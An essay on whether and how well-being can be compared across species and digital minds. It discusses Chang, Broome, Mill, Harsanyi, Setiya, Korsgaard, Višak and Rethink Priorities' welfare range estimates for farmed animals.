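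A theorist who accepts the judgment could still block the gradual improvement. Chang applies her principle about small changes only where we compare things by balancing one respect against another, and she gives an example where we don't. Economists who think different people's well-being can't be balanced may still use the Pareto rule, which ranks one state of affairs above another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Suppose your well-being is 10 and mine is 9 in one state, while yours is 9 and mine is 10 in another. The rule doesn't rank these states. But if your well-being in the second state rises to 10, that state becomes better than the first, so a small change has made incomparable states comparable.

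A kind-relative theorist could similarly hold that a creature whose life is good for it is better off than a creature of another kind whose life is bad for it, and that no other comparisons across kinds are possible. A whale at 60 on the whale scale would then be better off than a man at −1 on the human scale, but incomparable with a man at +1. This rule is consistent and blocks Chang's argument. But it is hard to believe that the whale stops being better off than the man as soon as his pain eases enough to make his life barely worth living. Anyone who rejects that result must accept that human goods can be weighed against whale goods to some extent.

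### Broome's case for vagueness

Constantinescu (2011) writes in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* that most philosophers follow Raz in thinking that when two things are incomparable, it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good. Broome (1997) argues in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* that these statements are usually neither true nor false.

Broome imagines churches ranked by impressiveness, from St Peter's in Rome down to a small gospel chapel, and compares each with Stonehenge. St Peter's is more impressive than Stonehenge and the chapel is less so, but for some churches in the middle there is no definite answer. He analyses these cases with what he calls the *collapsing principle*: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, but not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. He supports it with an example about Canberra, where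 suburbs are named after great Australians. Suppose it is false that Wye was a greater Australian than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. The next suburb should clearly be named after Exe, and Broome thinks this could be clear only if Exe was the greater Australian.

We can rank human lives from excellent to wretched and compare each with the life of a thriving whale. Suppose that for some human lives in the middle, it is false that either life is better than the other. The upper edge of this middle zone is presumably blurred, so there should be human lives near it for which it is vague whether they are better than the whale's. For these lives, it is false that the whale's life is better but not false that the human life is better. By the collapsing principle, it follows that the human life is better, so the case wasn't vague. The zone must then have a sharp edge, where a trivial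 benefit, such as one more pleasant afternoon, turns a human life that is definitely not better than the whale's into one that definitely is.

Broome can't believe in such edges, so he concludes that it is vague which life is better throughout the middle zone. His own view also leaves an edge, between lives that are definitely better than the whale's and lives for which this is neither true nor false. He admits that this is paradoxical but thinks the alternative is worse.

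The argument depends heavily on the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have found many counterexamples to it. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without it. Chang objects that people may settle borderline cases arbitrarily, but not hard comparisons. Suppose Jack and Jill have to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. They could toss a coin, and if they put him in different groups, they wouldn't really be disagreeing. But if Jack says Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill says he wasn't, they have something to argue about that a coin can't settle.

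People who disagreed about whether the whale or the woman was better off would also argue. They might compare what a whale gets from calling to other whales with what a woman gets from conversation. This is some evidence against Broome's view of such cases, but only if there is a fact about how their well-being compares, and Setiya would say there isn't.

Parity and vagueness both presuppose a covering value. Lives that are on a par are comparable in some respect, and it can be vague which of two lives is better only if "better off" could apply between them. Someone who thinks the only standards of well-being are those specific to each kind has no reason to accept either as an account of comparisons across kinds. A kind-relative theorist who admits some shared goods, such as freedom from pain, can accept either, or hold that the lives as a whole are incomparable.

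### A range of exchange rates

Lives can also be comparable to a limited extent. Consider an example with invented figures. Suppose a grant could give a human 5 units of well-being on the human scale or a digital mind 20 units on its own scale. Let *r* be the number of human units that one digital unit is worth. Suppose also that we have good reason to reject any *r* below 0.1 or above 1, but no reason to prefer one value in that range to another.

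| Digital mind's gain | Worth in human units | Compared with a human gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 to 4 | human gains more |
| 20 | 2 to 20 | unsettled |
| 21 | 2.1 to 21 | unsettled |
| 100 | 10 to 100 | digital mind gains more |

At 20 digital units, the order is unsettled because the human gains more if *r* is below 0.25 and the digital mind gains more if it is above. At 100 digital units, the digital mind gains more at every admissible rate. The order is unsettled only when the digital gain is between 5 and 50 units. By Raz's test, the gains of 5 and 20 are also not equal, since raising 20 to 21 is an improvement but leaves the order unsettled.

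Broome discusses a model like this from the economist Amartya Sen, for comparing social arrangements that are better for some people and worse for others. Sen gives each person's good a range of possible weights, and counts one arrangement as better than another if it comes out ahead on every admissible set of weights. Broome points out that Sen doesn't say how the arrangements in the remaining pairs compare. They might be incomparable, on a par or vaguely ranked. The same three possibilities apply to gains of 5 human and 20 digital units.

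Having no exchange rate at all allows far fewer comparisons than having a range. If nothing rules out any positive value of *r*, a digital unit might be worth almost nothing or more than a whole human life. We then can't say that the digital mind gains more than the human, whether it gains 100 units or a million. We could still say that one policy is better than another if it gives both of them more, and that a creature that gains from a change does better from it than one that loses. If we also knew that *r* was at most 1, we could say that a human gain of 5 is larger than a digital gain of 4. So a defender of comparison can compare some gains without finding the correct rate, as long as she has a reason to reject the most extreme ones. To compare levels of well-being, she would also have to know which points on the two scales match.

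Broome offers a reason of this kind for human beings. Suppose some good fortune could go either to someone so rich that he would hardly notice it or to someone it would lift from grinding poverty to a comfortable and enjoyable life. Anyone who thinks that some outcomes are better than others should agree that it would be better for the poor person to have it. So we can sometimes weigh one person's good against another's, even if the exact weights are vague. In a parallel case between kinds, we could either give a human being a slightly nicer pen or free a digital mind from years of agony. If the digital mind would gain more, rates close to zero are wrong. The kind-relative theorist can object that Broome's two people share a kind, while the human being and the digital mind do not. But that objection is weak when the benefit is relief from agony, provided the digital mind feels pain as we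 do.

A comparison of this sort should also affect what we are willing to trade. Walden (2020), in *Incomparable Numbers*, describes a thief who says myrrh is ten times as valuable as frankincense but steals only the frankincense. Walden thinks we would suspect the thief of being insincere or irrational, or of meaning only that myrrh is valuable to others. He concludes that comparisons of value commit us to principles about what we would exchange for what. He uses this to argue that sound moral reasoning can't rely on comparing the value of persons. This doesn't rule out comparing their well-being, since a nurse who refuses to think of one patient as more valuable than another can still see which of them is in more pain.

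### What each claim implies for choice

Suppose a charity has to choose between helping a whale and a woman. If no covering value applies to their well-being, the charity must decide on some other basis, such as what it owes each of them. Chang thinks practical reason never requires us to choose by a value that doesn't cover the options. This fits Setiya's view that we can compare our reasons to help even where we can't compare the benefits.

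If well-being applies to both but their gains are incomparable, Chang thinks the charity can't justify its choice by appeal to well-being. A judge who can't compare two pianists' talent can't justify awarding a prize for talent to one of them. Other philosophers think it is enough to choose an option that isn't worse than any other, which would permit the charity to help either. If the gains are on a par, Chang agrees the charity may help either, and she adds that it can create a reason to stick with its choice by committing itself to one of them. If it is vague who would gain more, it may also be vague whom the charity should help.

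Commitment matters because a series of permissible choices can lead to a bad result. A donor who plans to give a human 5 units might switch to giving a digital mind 20, and then to giving the human 4. Neither switch is to a worse option, given the range of rates above, but the donor ends up doing less good than she first planned. Broome thinks the donor can avoid irrationality only if she repudiates her earlier decision when she changes her mind.

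Caspar Hare raises a different puzzle, about risk. Suppose a donor must choose between two plans whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. The first plan gives the human 5.1 units on heads and the digital mind 21 on tails. The second gives the digital mind 20 on heads and the human 5 on tails. However the coin lands, it is unsettled which plan has the better result, which suggests that neither plan is better. But the first plan offers an improved version of each prize at the same odds, and its expected benefit is higher at every admissible exchange rate. Hare thinks we should choose the plan with the improved prizes in such cases, though philosophers still disagree about this.

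## Comparing two lives by imagining one subject living both

Chang's taster can compare coffee with tea because she has drunk both, but nobody has lived as both a fox and a woman. If one subject could live both lives, its preference might rank them without anyone having to convert a fox scale into a human one. John Stuart Mill looked for judges who have experienced both things they compare. Harsanyi asked people to imagine being someone else, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.

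### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill says that the more valuable of two pleasures, considered merely as pleasures, is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, leaving aside any moral duty to prefer it. If they would choose it even if it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other pleasure that their nature allows, it is superior in quality, and quantity hardly matters. If these people disagree, the majority decides. Mill sees no alternative to this test, because he thinks that even to tell which of two pains is sharper, we have to rely on people who have felt both.

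Mill applies the test to whole ways of living. He says few people would agree to become a lower animal in return for "the fullest allowance of a beast's pleasures". He concludes that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and that a pig would disagree only because it knows just its own side of the question.

Mill requires his judges to be equally familiar with both pleasures and equally able to enjoy them. He uses this rule to dismiss people who love noble things in their youth and later sink into indolence, because he thinks they have lost the capacity for higher pleasures. But the rule also disqualifies human judges of a pig's life, much as Kraut's experience of human pleasures didn't equip him to judge a bat's. A person has never had a pig's sense of smell or its appetite for rooting in straw, so she, like the pig, knows only her own side. And if her nature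 limits how much she can enjoy straw, her refusal to trade poetry for that limited enjoyment is little evidence of how much a pig enjoys it.

Mill thinks the best explanation of people's refusal is a sense of dignity, which all human beings have in some form. This makes the refusal reasonable, because people would be unhappy in a life they felt was degrading. But a pig presumably has no such feeling, so the refusal is poor evidence about how good the pig's life is for the pig.

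In an essay for The Point, Korsgaard uses her view that art is not good for animals that can't appreciate it to argue against Mill. She considers a suggestion she finds in Kant, that a pleasure is higher if it develops our capacity for deeper pleasures of the same kind. A pleasure can develop only a capacity that a creature already has, so poetry is not a higher pleasure for a pig.

Korsgaard connects this with a problem about thoughts that begin "if I were you". When Darius made Alexander the Great an offer, Parmenio said he would accept it if he were Alexander. Alexander replied that he would too, if he were Parmenio. A woman who imagines living as a fox is in Parmenio's position. If she brings her own tastes with her, she will find the den boring and the raw vole disgusting. If she leaves them all behind, she will want whatever the fox wants and have no view about human pleasures such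 as concerts.

### Harsanyi's extended preferences

Harsanyi avoids part of this problem by including a creature's tastes in the description of its life. He assumes that the same psychological laws hold for everyone, which gives him a function V(*A*, *R*) for an individual's well-being, where *A* is her resources and *R* her psychological make-up. As Adler explains in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014), Harsanyi's spectator ranks possible lives by imagining herself as the people who would live them. If we extend the method to foxes, the spectator compares eating a raw vole with a fox's senses and appetites to hearing a concert with a woman's, rather than asking whether she would enjoy the vole herself.

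Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain how extended preferences could link two separate scales. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Each ranks only their own dinners. But someone might also prefer eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. This is an *extended preference*, and a full set of them would rank both people's situations in a single order. If the set included preferences between gambles, it would also provide a common unit.

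For this to work, the chooser has to understand what each life is like for the creature that lives it. Harsanyi admits this may be impossible even between people. If a group claims to love an esoteric form of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. It would presumably be harder to judge what a whale gets from calling to other whales.

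The chooser must also rank the possibilities within each life as the creature itself does. Greaves and Lederman borrow from Broome the example of Olga, who values intellectual achievement, and Neil, who values high earnings. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she wants them frustrated if she ever comes to hold them. Similarly, a woman who loves poetry might rather be a pig that heard sonnets and had no straw than a pig with straw, which is plainly the wrong ranking for the pig. She can correct it by deferring to the pig about straw, but she must still rank the pig's life against a woman's herself, because the pig's preferences don't cover that comparison.

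This method gives a single ranking only if different choosers agree. Harsanyi argued that they would. People's preferences differ, he said, because of causes such as genes and upbringing, so everyone would rank the lives alike if each life were described fully, including the causes of its tastes. Greaves and Lederman follow Broome in rejecting this. Olga's own upbringing still shapes her preferences after we add everyone's upbringing to the descriptions. She still prefers an academic's life with an academic's tastes and history to a banker's life with a banker's tastes and history, and Neil still prefers the reverse.

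People would probably disagree just as much about foxes and women. If one life is better than another only when every informed chooser prefers it, a single eccentric can prevent a comparison. Greaves and Lederman point out that, on this view, more education wouldn't make a life better if even one informed person thought education was bad. We could secure agreement by requiring rational choosers to prefer whatever is in fact better. But Greaves and Lederman argue that the facts about well-being would then lack the proper basis in preferences that extended preferences were supposed to provide.

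These objections are less serious for a hedonist, who can treat the imagined choice as a fallible estimate of how good each life feels. The kind-relative theorist thinks there is nothing to estimate, and a human chooser's preference between the two lives gives the theorist little reason to think otherwise.

### Which creature to become and which is better off

In *Humanism*, Setiya separates the question of which creature you should prefer to become from the question of which is better off. A mother might refuse to become a whale because her children need her, however good a whale's life is, and a bored diver might agree out of curiosity. We can't infer from either choice how much well-being a whale has.

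A critic can exclude such reasons by asking which life would be better *for you*. Suppose a wizard could turn you into a thriving whale, and this would be worse for you than remaining a thriving human being. It seems to follow that the whale's life would contain less well-being. Setiya could reply that "worse for you" refers to the standard for human beings, which a whale can't meet. But after the change you would be a whale, and it would be odd to keep judging your life by the human standard. Korsgaard replies more simply that the whale would not be you.

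### Whether one individual could live both lives

Korsgaard argues that a dog changed enough to benefit from a human life would no longer be the same individual. She extends this point to proposals to remake wild animals so that they no longer hunt one another. If we changed their natures extensively, she argues, we would be replacing them with other animals rather than benefiting them. If she is right, no single subject could live both a dog's life and a human one, so we can't ask which life would be better for that subject.

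Other writers describe similar changes without supposing that the animal ceases to exist. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* imagines a god who frees a factory-farmed pig and gives her the reasoning powers of a superintelligent machine. It accepts that *this pig's* life could, in a very broad sense of "could", go very well, and sets the case aside only because such a remote possibility doesn't tell us how to treat actual pigs. McMahan likewise assumes that his Superchimp survives the loss of its childlike mind.

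Human beings also survive large changes in what is good for them. A man may benefit from a demanding job and an honest critic, neither of which would have been of use to him as an infant. Korsgaard can reply that growing up is part of a human life, since she regards infancy as a stage of life and not a kind of creature. The same reply applies to a caterpillar, which crawls and chews leaves before it becomes a butterfly that flies and drinks nectar, because both stages belong to one life form. Korsgaard must therefore hold that an individual ceases to exist because it has left its life form, not simply because it has changed a great deal.

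But the butterfly is also a problem for anyone who hopes to compare lives by imagining a single subject living both. We know from natural history that a healthy caterpillar turns into a butterfly, but that doesn't settle whether a good day as a butterfly is better for the insect than a good day as a caterpillar. On a kind-relative account, there might be no answer, even though the same insect lives through both days.

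A person enhanced in small steps is a harder case for Korsgaard, because such changes are not part of the human life form. Suppose surgeons improve a woman's memory by 1 per cent every year and keep her alive for seven centuries, until her memory is about a thousand times as good. After each operation she keeps her friends and her plans, and she changes less in a year than a toddler does. It is hard to believe that any operation ended her existence. But if she survived each one, she survived them all, because identity is transitive. Korsgaard must either accept that one individual can come to benefit from a life very unlike a human one, or say that at some point a tiny improvement in memory replaced the woman with someone else.

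She could instead appeal to her view that selves are more or less unified. The woman's memories and character may connect her closely to herself a year later and hardly at all to the being at the end, so her stake in that being's life may fade gradually. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a model that fits this view. He ranks some pairs of mental and physical states but not others, and applies the model both to different people and to one person whose psychological identity changes. This is plausible, but it suggests that comparison becomes harder as lives grow less alike, not that it becomes impossible between different kinds.

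The identity reply, even if correct, doesn't show that lives of different kinds are incomparable. Adam can't become Bella, yet Korsgaard is willing to compare what a rescue does for him with what chocolate does for her. Greaves and Lederman add that we can prefer things we know are impossible for us. A sick man can prefer being well even when he knows he will never recover, and someone can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. If no dog could survive becoming human, no dog could gain or lose by the change, but a dog's life might still be better or worse for the dog than a human's life is for the human.

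### A series of intermediate creatures

Another argument for comparison doesn't require any creature to change. Foxes and humans have a common ancestor. We can start with a fox, go back through its mother, grandmother and so on to that ancestor, and then come forward to a woman alive today. Each neighbouring pair in this series is a mother and her offspring. If we can compare well-being between creatures at all, we can presumably compare a mother's with her offspring's.

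It doesn't follow that we can compare the fox with the woman, because comparability is not transitive. Suppose we apply the Pareto rule to two goods within a life instead of to two people. A life that scores 1 and 3 and a life that scores 3 and 1 are both worse than a life that scores 4 and 4, but the rule doesn't rank the first two against each other.

"Better off than", by contrast, does seem to be transitive, so the argument is much stronger if every step is an improvement:

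1. There could be a series from a fox to a woman in which each creature is better off than the one before it.
2. If *x* is better off than *y*, and *y* is better off than *z*, then *x* is better off than *z*.
3. So some woman could be better off than some fox.

We can imagine a series of creatures whose lives get steadily better, although the lives of the real ancestors of foxes and women did not. The first is a fox with mange, in constant pain. Each later creature is slightly more like a human being and in slightly less pain, and the last is a thriving woman. We could show in the same way that a fox can be better off than a woman, by starting with a wretched woman and ending with a thriving fox.

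Greaves and Lederman think it highly plausible that "better off than" can't run in a circle, with a person better off in situation A than in B, in B than in C, and in C than in A. They note that Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin disagree. The second premise requires a little more than the absence of circles, because there could be no circles even if the fox and the woman were incomparable. But the premise is hard to deny. If a fox cub is better off than its mother, and she is better off than her own mother was, the cub is surely better off than its grandmother was.

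A kind-relative theorist who wants to rule out all comparisons between kinds should therefore reject the first premise. She might say that one of the steps crosses from one kind to another, and that there is no answer to which creature is better off across that step. But the two creatures differ no more than any mother and daughter do, except that one is in less pain, and it is very hard to believe that this one is not better off. The theorist could avoid a sharp boundary by adding that it is vague where one kind ends and the next begins, but she would still have to doubt that being in less pain makes a creature better off than its almost identical neighbour.

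Her better reply is that each step is an improvement by a slightly different standard. If Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is richer than Carl, nothing follows about Ann and Carl. Similarly, the second creature might be better off than the first by one standard, and the third better off than the second by another. This fits her view that the standard changes with a creature's way of life. But she must then explain why we can compare the cub with its grandmother in this way, but not creatures a million generations apart. That is especially hard when every improvement is a reduction in pain, which seems to matter in the same way throughout.

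Saying that the standard changes gradually is not enough either. Suppose that a woman's well-being consists of happiness and satisfaction with her life as a whole, whereas a fox's consists of happiness alone. If the change were sudden, satisfaction with life would be part of some creature's well-being but not of her mother's. We can avoid this by writing well-being as *h* + *ws*, where *h* is happiness, *s* is satisfaction with life, and the weight *w* rises slowly from 0 for the fox to 1 for the woman. But if a unit of happiness counts equally throughout, the formula puts every creature in the series on one scale, and the kind-relative theorist denies that there is such a scale.

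The series is much less help in comparing two thriving creatures, because there is little pain left to remove. Suppose the fox and its neighbour in the series each have 80 per cent of what their own kind allows, and the neighbour has a slightly richer memory. If the richer memory makes it better off, a long series of such steps will place a thriving woman above a thriving fox. If only the percentage matters, all the creatures at 80 per cent are equally well off, and a fox at 90 per cent is better off than any of them. To choose between these rankings, we need to know how to convert one creature's scale into its neighbour's, and we can't work that out from the fact that the two differ only slightly. The kind-relative theorist can therefore concede that the thriving woman is better off than the fox with mange, and still deny that there is an answer when both are thriving. But that concession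 means giving up Setiya's claim that no standard of well-being applies across kinds.

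## Capacity for well-being as a scale across species

Suppose a fox and a woman each have 80 per cent of the well-being their kinds allow. We can't tell which is better off without knowing how good 100 per cent would be for each. Some researchers hope to find out by comparing creatures' capacities for well-being, meaning how good and how bad things can get for them. If we could place those limits on one scale, we could convert any creature's percentage into an amount measured in a common unit.

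The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that the limits are the same for every creature that can fare well or badly, so the percentages are already comparable. Bob Fischer and his colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, think the limits probably differ between species and have published estimates of how much.

### Višak's case for equal capacity

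In *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, Višak (2022) opposes the common assumption that cleverer creatures can be better off. She accepts that humans can think and feel things that mice can't, but denies that this makes a happy human better off than a happy mouse. Shelly Kagan, by contrast, counts friendship and achievement among the goods of a life, and concludes that animals capable of them can fare better than animals that aren't. According to Faria's (2024) review of the book, Višak replies by asking why a solitary animal should be worse off than a sociable one merely because it has no relationships.

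That reply removes one reason to think that capacities differ. Višak gives three further arguments that they are equal. Fischer and Timmerman (2024) set out and reject these arguments in another review of *Capacity for Welfare across Species*.

She begins with how animal welfare scientists talk. On her reading, they assess a hen by how much of the good available to it the hen has. Let *g* be the net good an animal has and *G* the most it could have. If its welfare is *g*/*G*, every animal can in principle score 1, and none can score more. Fischer and Timmerman see no reason to defer to these scientists about what well-being is. The scientists want to improve how farmers keep animals, so they need a measure that compares hens with hens.

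Višak also thinks that, hedonism aside, the most plausible theories of well-being treat it as a proportion. Peter Sandøe writes that a subject's welfare at a given time depends on how closely its situation, as it sees it, matches its preferences. On Višak's reading, a bee that wants nectar and has found some could be as well off as a woman with a hundred satisfied ambitions. Fischer and Timmerman answer that Sandøe's remark implies only that a closer match makes a given creature better off. The number and strength of its satisfied preferences might matter too.

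Faria lists self-fulfilment among the theories that fit Višak's view, which brings Višak close to the Aristotelians. Setiya and Višak could both start from the premise that a whale and a carp each have their own standard. If both animals fully meet their standards, Setiya says there is no answer to which is better off, and Višak says they are equally well off. Višak's answer depends on treating well-being as the degree to which an animal meets its standard, like how full a cup is regardless of its size. This is a further claim about what well-being is, which doesn't follow from a kind-relative standard and needs its own defence.

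Višak's last argument is meant for hedonists. She thinks pleasure and pain evolved to help animals pick the actions that meet their needs and keep them alive. Every animal has options to choose between, so she thinks it would make little sense for one species to feel only mild pleasure and discomfort while another ranged from ecstasy to agony. Fischer and Timmerman compare this with eyesight. Eyes also evolved because they are useful, but we have no reason to think that an owl's superb vision is exactly as useful to the owl as telling light from dark is to a naked mole rat. Also, if feelings only have to put an animal's options in order, a scale of faint feelings would work as well as a scale of strong ones, so we have no reason to expect the scales of different species to be either equal or different.

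### A bee and a human being with equal maxima

If bees can feel, which Višak leaves to the evidence, then on her view a honeybee at its best moment is exactly as well off as a woman at hers. Their whole lives need not be equally good, because Višak also thinks a longer life has room for more well-being. A summer worker bee lives about six weeks and a human perhaps eighty years, so the woman's life could contain about 700 times as much well-being.

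Cats would have less well-being over their lives than people, even if they were just as happy from day to day, because their lives are shorter. Faria points out that egalitarians might then have to shift resources from people to cats. Višak answers that such concern would do no good, since we can't prolong a cat's natural life expectancy. Faria notes that this answer depends on the state of technology. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne has argued that if we could radically enhance animals, we might be obliged to.

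If a bee at its best has as much well-being as a woman at her best, a hive of 50,000 such bees would together have 50,000 times as much as she does. Višak discusses a similar objection, that her view might require us to promote climate change if a warmer world contained many more insects. She replies that existing is neither better nor worse for an insect than never existing, so we have no reason to create more of them. Faria adds that most insects die young and painfully, and that more insects would probably mean more misery.

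Neither reply helps a beekeeper who can afford to treat either an existing hive for mites or her own migraines, but not both. Suppose the hive has 50,000 bees and the mites have lowered each one from 80 to 60 per cent of its maximum well-being. On Višak's view, curing the hive then does as much good, for as long as the bees live, as raising 50,000 people by 20 percentage points. Someone could accept that result, but it is a lot to accept on the basis of three arguments that each have a serious gap.

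### Raising a percentage by shrinking a life

Fischer and Timmerman also argue that theories that measure only a proportion are false. They imagine Elderly Eileen, who has many strong preferences, all satisfied except for a very faint wish that the Phoenix Suns would win the basketball championship, which they never will. A pill would replace all her preferences with a single, equally faint wish that the Suns lose. If Eileen had 100 preferences, the pill would raise the share that are satisfied from 99 to 100 per cent. A theory that measures only the proportion implies that she ought to take the pill for her own sake, which is absurd.

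Fischer and Timmerman think the problem is general, because we can raise any fraction by shrinking its denominator. This is convincing when the standard is a person's own preferences. The argument is weaker against a kind-relative theory, since the pill doesn't change what a good human life is, and Eileen would fall far short of one after taking it. To shrink her standard, someone would have to change her kind, perhaps by turning her into a perfectly contented bee. Korsgaard would deny that the bee was Eileen. But if it was, the proportional theory implies that the change was good for her, which is at least as hard to believe as the result about the pill.

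### How Rethink Priorities estimates a welfare range

Fischer led the Moral Weight Project, which ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*. An animal's *welfare range* is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at a given time. *The Welfare Range Table* suggests that for a pig, this might be the difference between full health at a farm sanctuary and a botched slaughter. The human range is the unit, so a range of 0.5 means roughly that an animal's best and worst experiences are half as intense as ours. The "best" human state is the average condition of a person in full health, rather than the height of ecstasy.

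Rethink Priorities distinguishes the range from capacity for welfare, which is the range multiplied by lifespan. An animal that has half the range of a human and lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity of a human who lives for 80. The range is more useful for most decisions, because people usually want to know how much suffering a reform would prevent, not how much a whole life could contain.

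The project assumes both hedonism and the principle that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. The principle matters only for turning welfare ranges into moral weights, but without hedonism the ranges themselves would mean something else.

There is no agreed way to measure how intense a feeling is, so the researchers started with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. An animal might use these feelings to judge how good or bad something is, to compare unlike options on a single scale, or to learn. Under each theory, the strength of an animal's feelings may be linked to the complexity of its representations, decisions or emotions. The researchers then listed over 100 traits that might indicate this complexity, including parental care, a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, in which an animal stops a behaviour that no longer brings a reward and switches to another.

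Reviewers searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in eleven farmed species. Rethink Priorities graded every trait on a five-step scale from "likely no" to "likely yes", and recorded "unknown" where the reviewers found nothing relevant. Several models converted these grades into ranges, and simulations combined the models to give a spread of estimates for each species.

The team made two further adjustments. The first used the flicker rate at which a light begins to look steady to an animal, which might indicate how much experience the animal has per second. The researchers gave only a 40 per cent chance that this measure roughly tracks the rate of experience, so they discounted it. Some animals have a higher threshold than humans, which helps explain why a few estimates are above 1. The second adjustment lowered each estimate to reflect the chance that the species feels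 nothing.

| Species | Median | From 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
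| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The bee's median of 0.071 reflects both how likely bees are to be sentient and how strongly they feel if they are, so it doesn't mean that a bee's best moment is 7 per cent as good as a woman's. The project's technical document, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, puts the median probability that bees are sentient at 0.42, with a spread from 0.04 to 0.91. A figure this low could therefore reflect confidence that bees feel faintly, or doubt that they feel anything combined with the view that any feelings they have are fairly strong. Višak's claim concerns only creatures that do have well-being, so the table doesn't directly contradict her.

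Assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient, the team also gave a probability of 0.65 that the ranges of humans, pigs, chickens, carp and salmon lie within a factor of ten of one another, and 0.7 that none of the four nonhuman species has more than double the range of another. It was less sure about invertebrates, giving a probability of 0.6 that their ranges are within a factor of a hundred of these animals'.

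*Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer 2024) collects the project's work in a book and includes a chapter answering Višak. The book still gives 10 per cent of the weight to a model on which all the ranges are equal, which the team had earlier left out because it might seem to favour animals. In *New Open Access Book*, his announcement of the book, Fischer says the main result is that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones.

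### Hens in cages and years of human health

Rethink Priorities illustrates the method with hens that move from conventional cages to a cage-free system. It supposes that a caged hen is half as badly off as a hen can be, and that a cage-free hen is a quarter as badly off as a hen can be. The method therefore depends on judging how a hen is doing by the standard for hens, and uses the welfare range only to convert that judgment to a scale shared across species.

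If the human range runs from −50 to 50, a hen's range at the median of 0.332 runs from −16.6 to 16.6. The caged hen is at −8.3 and the cage-free hen at −4.15, so moving a hen out of a cage adds 4.15 units for each year she lives. A year in full health is worth 50 units for a person, so the hen's yearly gain is 0.083 of that. On these figures, keeping 12 hens cage-free instead of caged for a year does about as much good as giving one person an extra year of healthy life.

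Because the range is uncertain, the number of hens needed varies from fewer than 5 at the 95th percentile to 2,000 at the 5th.

The result also depends on where zero falls. The calculation assumes that a hen's life can get as good as it can get bad. If instead nine tenths of the hen's range lies below zero, it runs from about −29.9 to 3.3. The width is the same, but the move is now worth about 7.5 units, and 7 hens are enough. A welfare range on its own gives the width of a creature's scale but not its position, so we can't use it to determine which of two creatures is better off without also knowing where each one's neutral point lies.

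### Goods other than pleasure

In Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, Fischer argues that replacing hedonism with another theory of well-being would change the comparison by less than a factor of ten. A critic who rejects hedonism might otherwise think the figures far too generous to hens, because hens can't do philosophy or keep a promise. Fischer asks the reader to imagine Tortured Tim, who is in extreme physical agony but still has friends, knowledge and other goods. It would be irrational for Tim to prolong his life by a day of torture for the sake of those goods, so they don't outweigh the pain.

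Suppose pleasure and pain alone give Tim a range from −50 to 50. If he is at −50 and his other goods don't lift him to zero, they are worth less than 50, so adding them widens his range from 100 to less than 150. Torture may also have deprived him of half of these goods, such as acting autonomously. The full set might then be worth up to 100, which would double his range. If there are also bads other than pain that matter as much, such as being violated, his range could triple. Fischer raises the limit on this increase from three times to ten to be cautious. If hens have a tenth of our range of pleasure and pain and none of the other goods or bads, tripling the human range would reduce theirs to about 0.03 of ours.

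The argument is a good answer to someone who holds one theory of well-being for all creatures and thinks that hens have fewer of the goods on the list. It is less effective against Kraut. He can agree that Tim's friendships don't outweigh torture and still hold that enough friendship is better than any amount of *mild* pleasure. If so, a multiplier of three or ten doesn't capture the difference between a rich human life and a contented hen's.

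A scale of capacity for well-being doesn't answer a kind-relative theorist. Fischer assumes that the same theory of well-being is true of every creature, and he says that without this assumption there might be no differences in welfare range. If reasoning belongs to the standard for human beings and dust-bathing to the standard for hens, we have no grounds for giving humans a wider range because they have goods that the standard for hens doesn't include. The kind-relative theorist then has to choose between Višak's view that the two maxima are equal and Setiya's view that the two ranges have no common unit.

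People who think well-being consists of experience can still disagree with the project about what to measure. Dung (2023), in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, suggests that experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant may contribute to well-being. He cites David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, conscious beings with no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Killing a Vulcan for no good reason seems monstrous, although its welfare range would be zero if only pleasure and pain counted. Dung adds that an equally intense pain might be worse for a creature with the sense that it is *itself* the one suffering. If so, two animals with equally strong pains could differ in how badly off they can be.

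### Traits that resemble ours

The project scores animals on a list of traits that human researchers drew up, so it may measure how much an animal is like us. A fish species that abandons its eggs lacks parental care, but that seems irrelevant to how much a hook hurts the fish. Višak's question about the solitary animal applies here too, since a trait may matter a great deal in one way of life and not at all in another.

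Rethink Priorities replies that each trait is on the list because some theory of pleasure and pain links it to differences in welfare range, not because humans have it. It admits that the list could be better, but it had no independent way to check the results, so it had no basis for removing traits and preferred to include too many. It also scored traits as present or absent, even where they obviously come in degrees, because it feared that any estimate of degree, such as how much more parental care a human gives than a hen, would bring in assumptions that favour humans.

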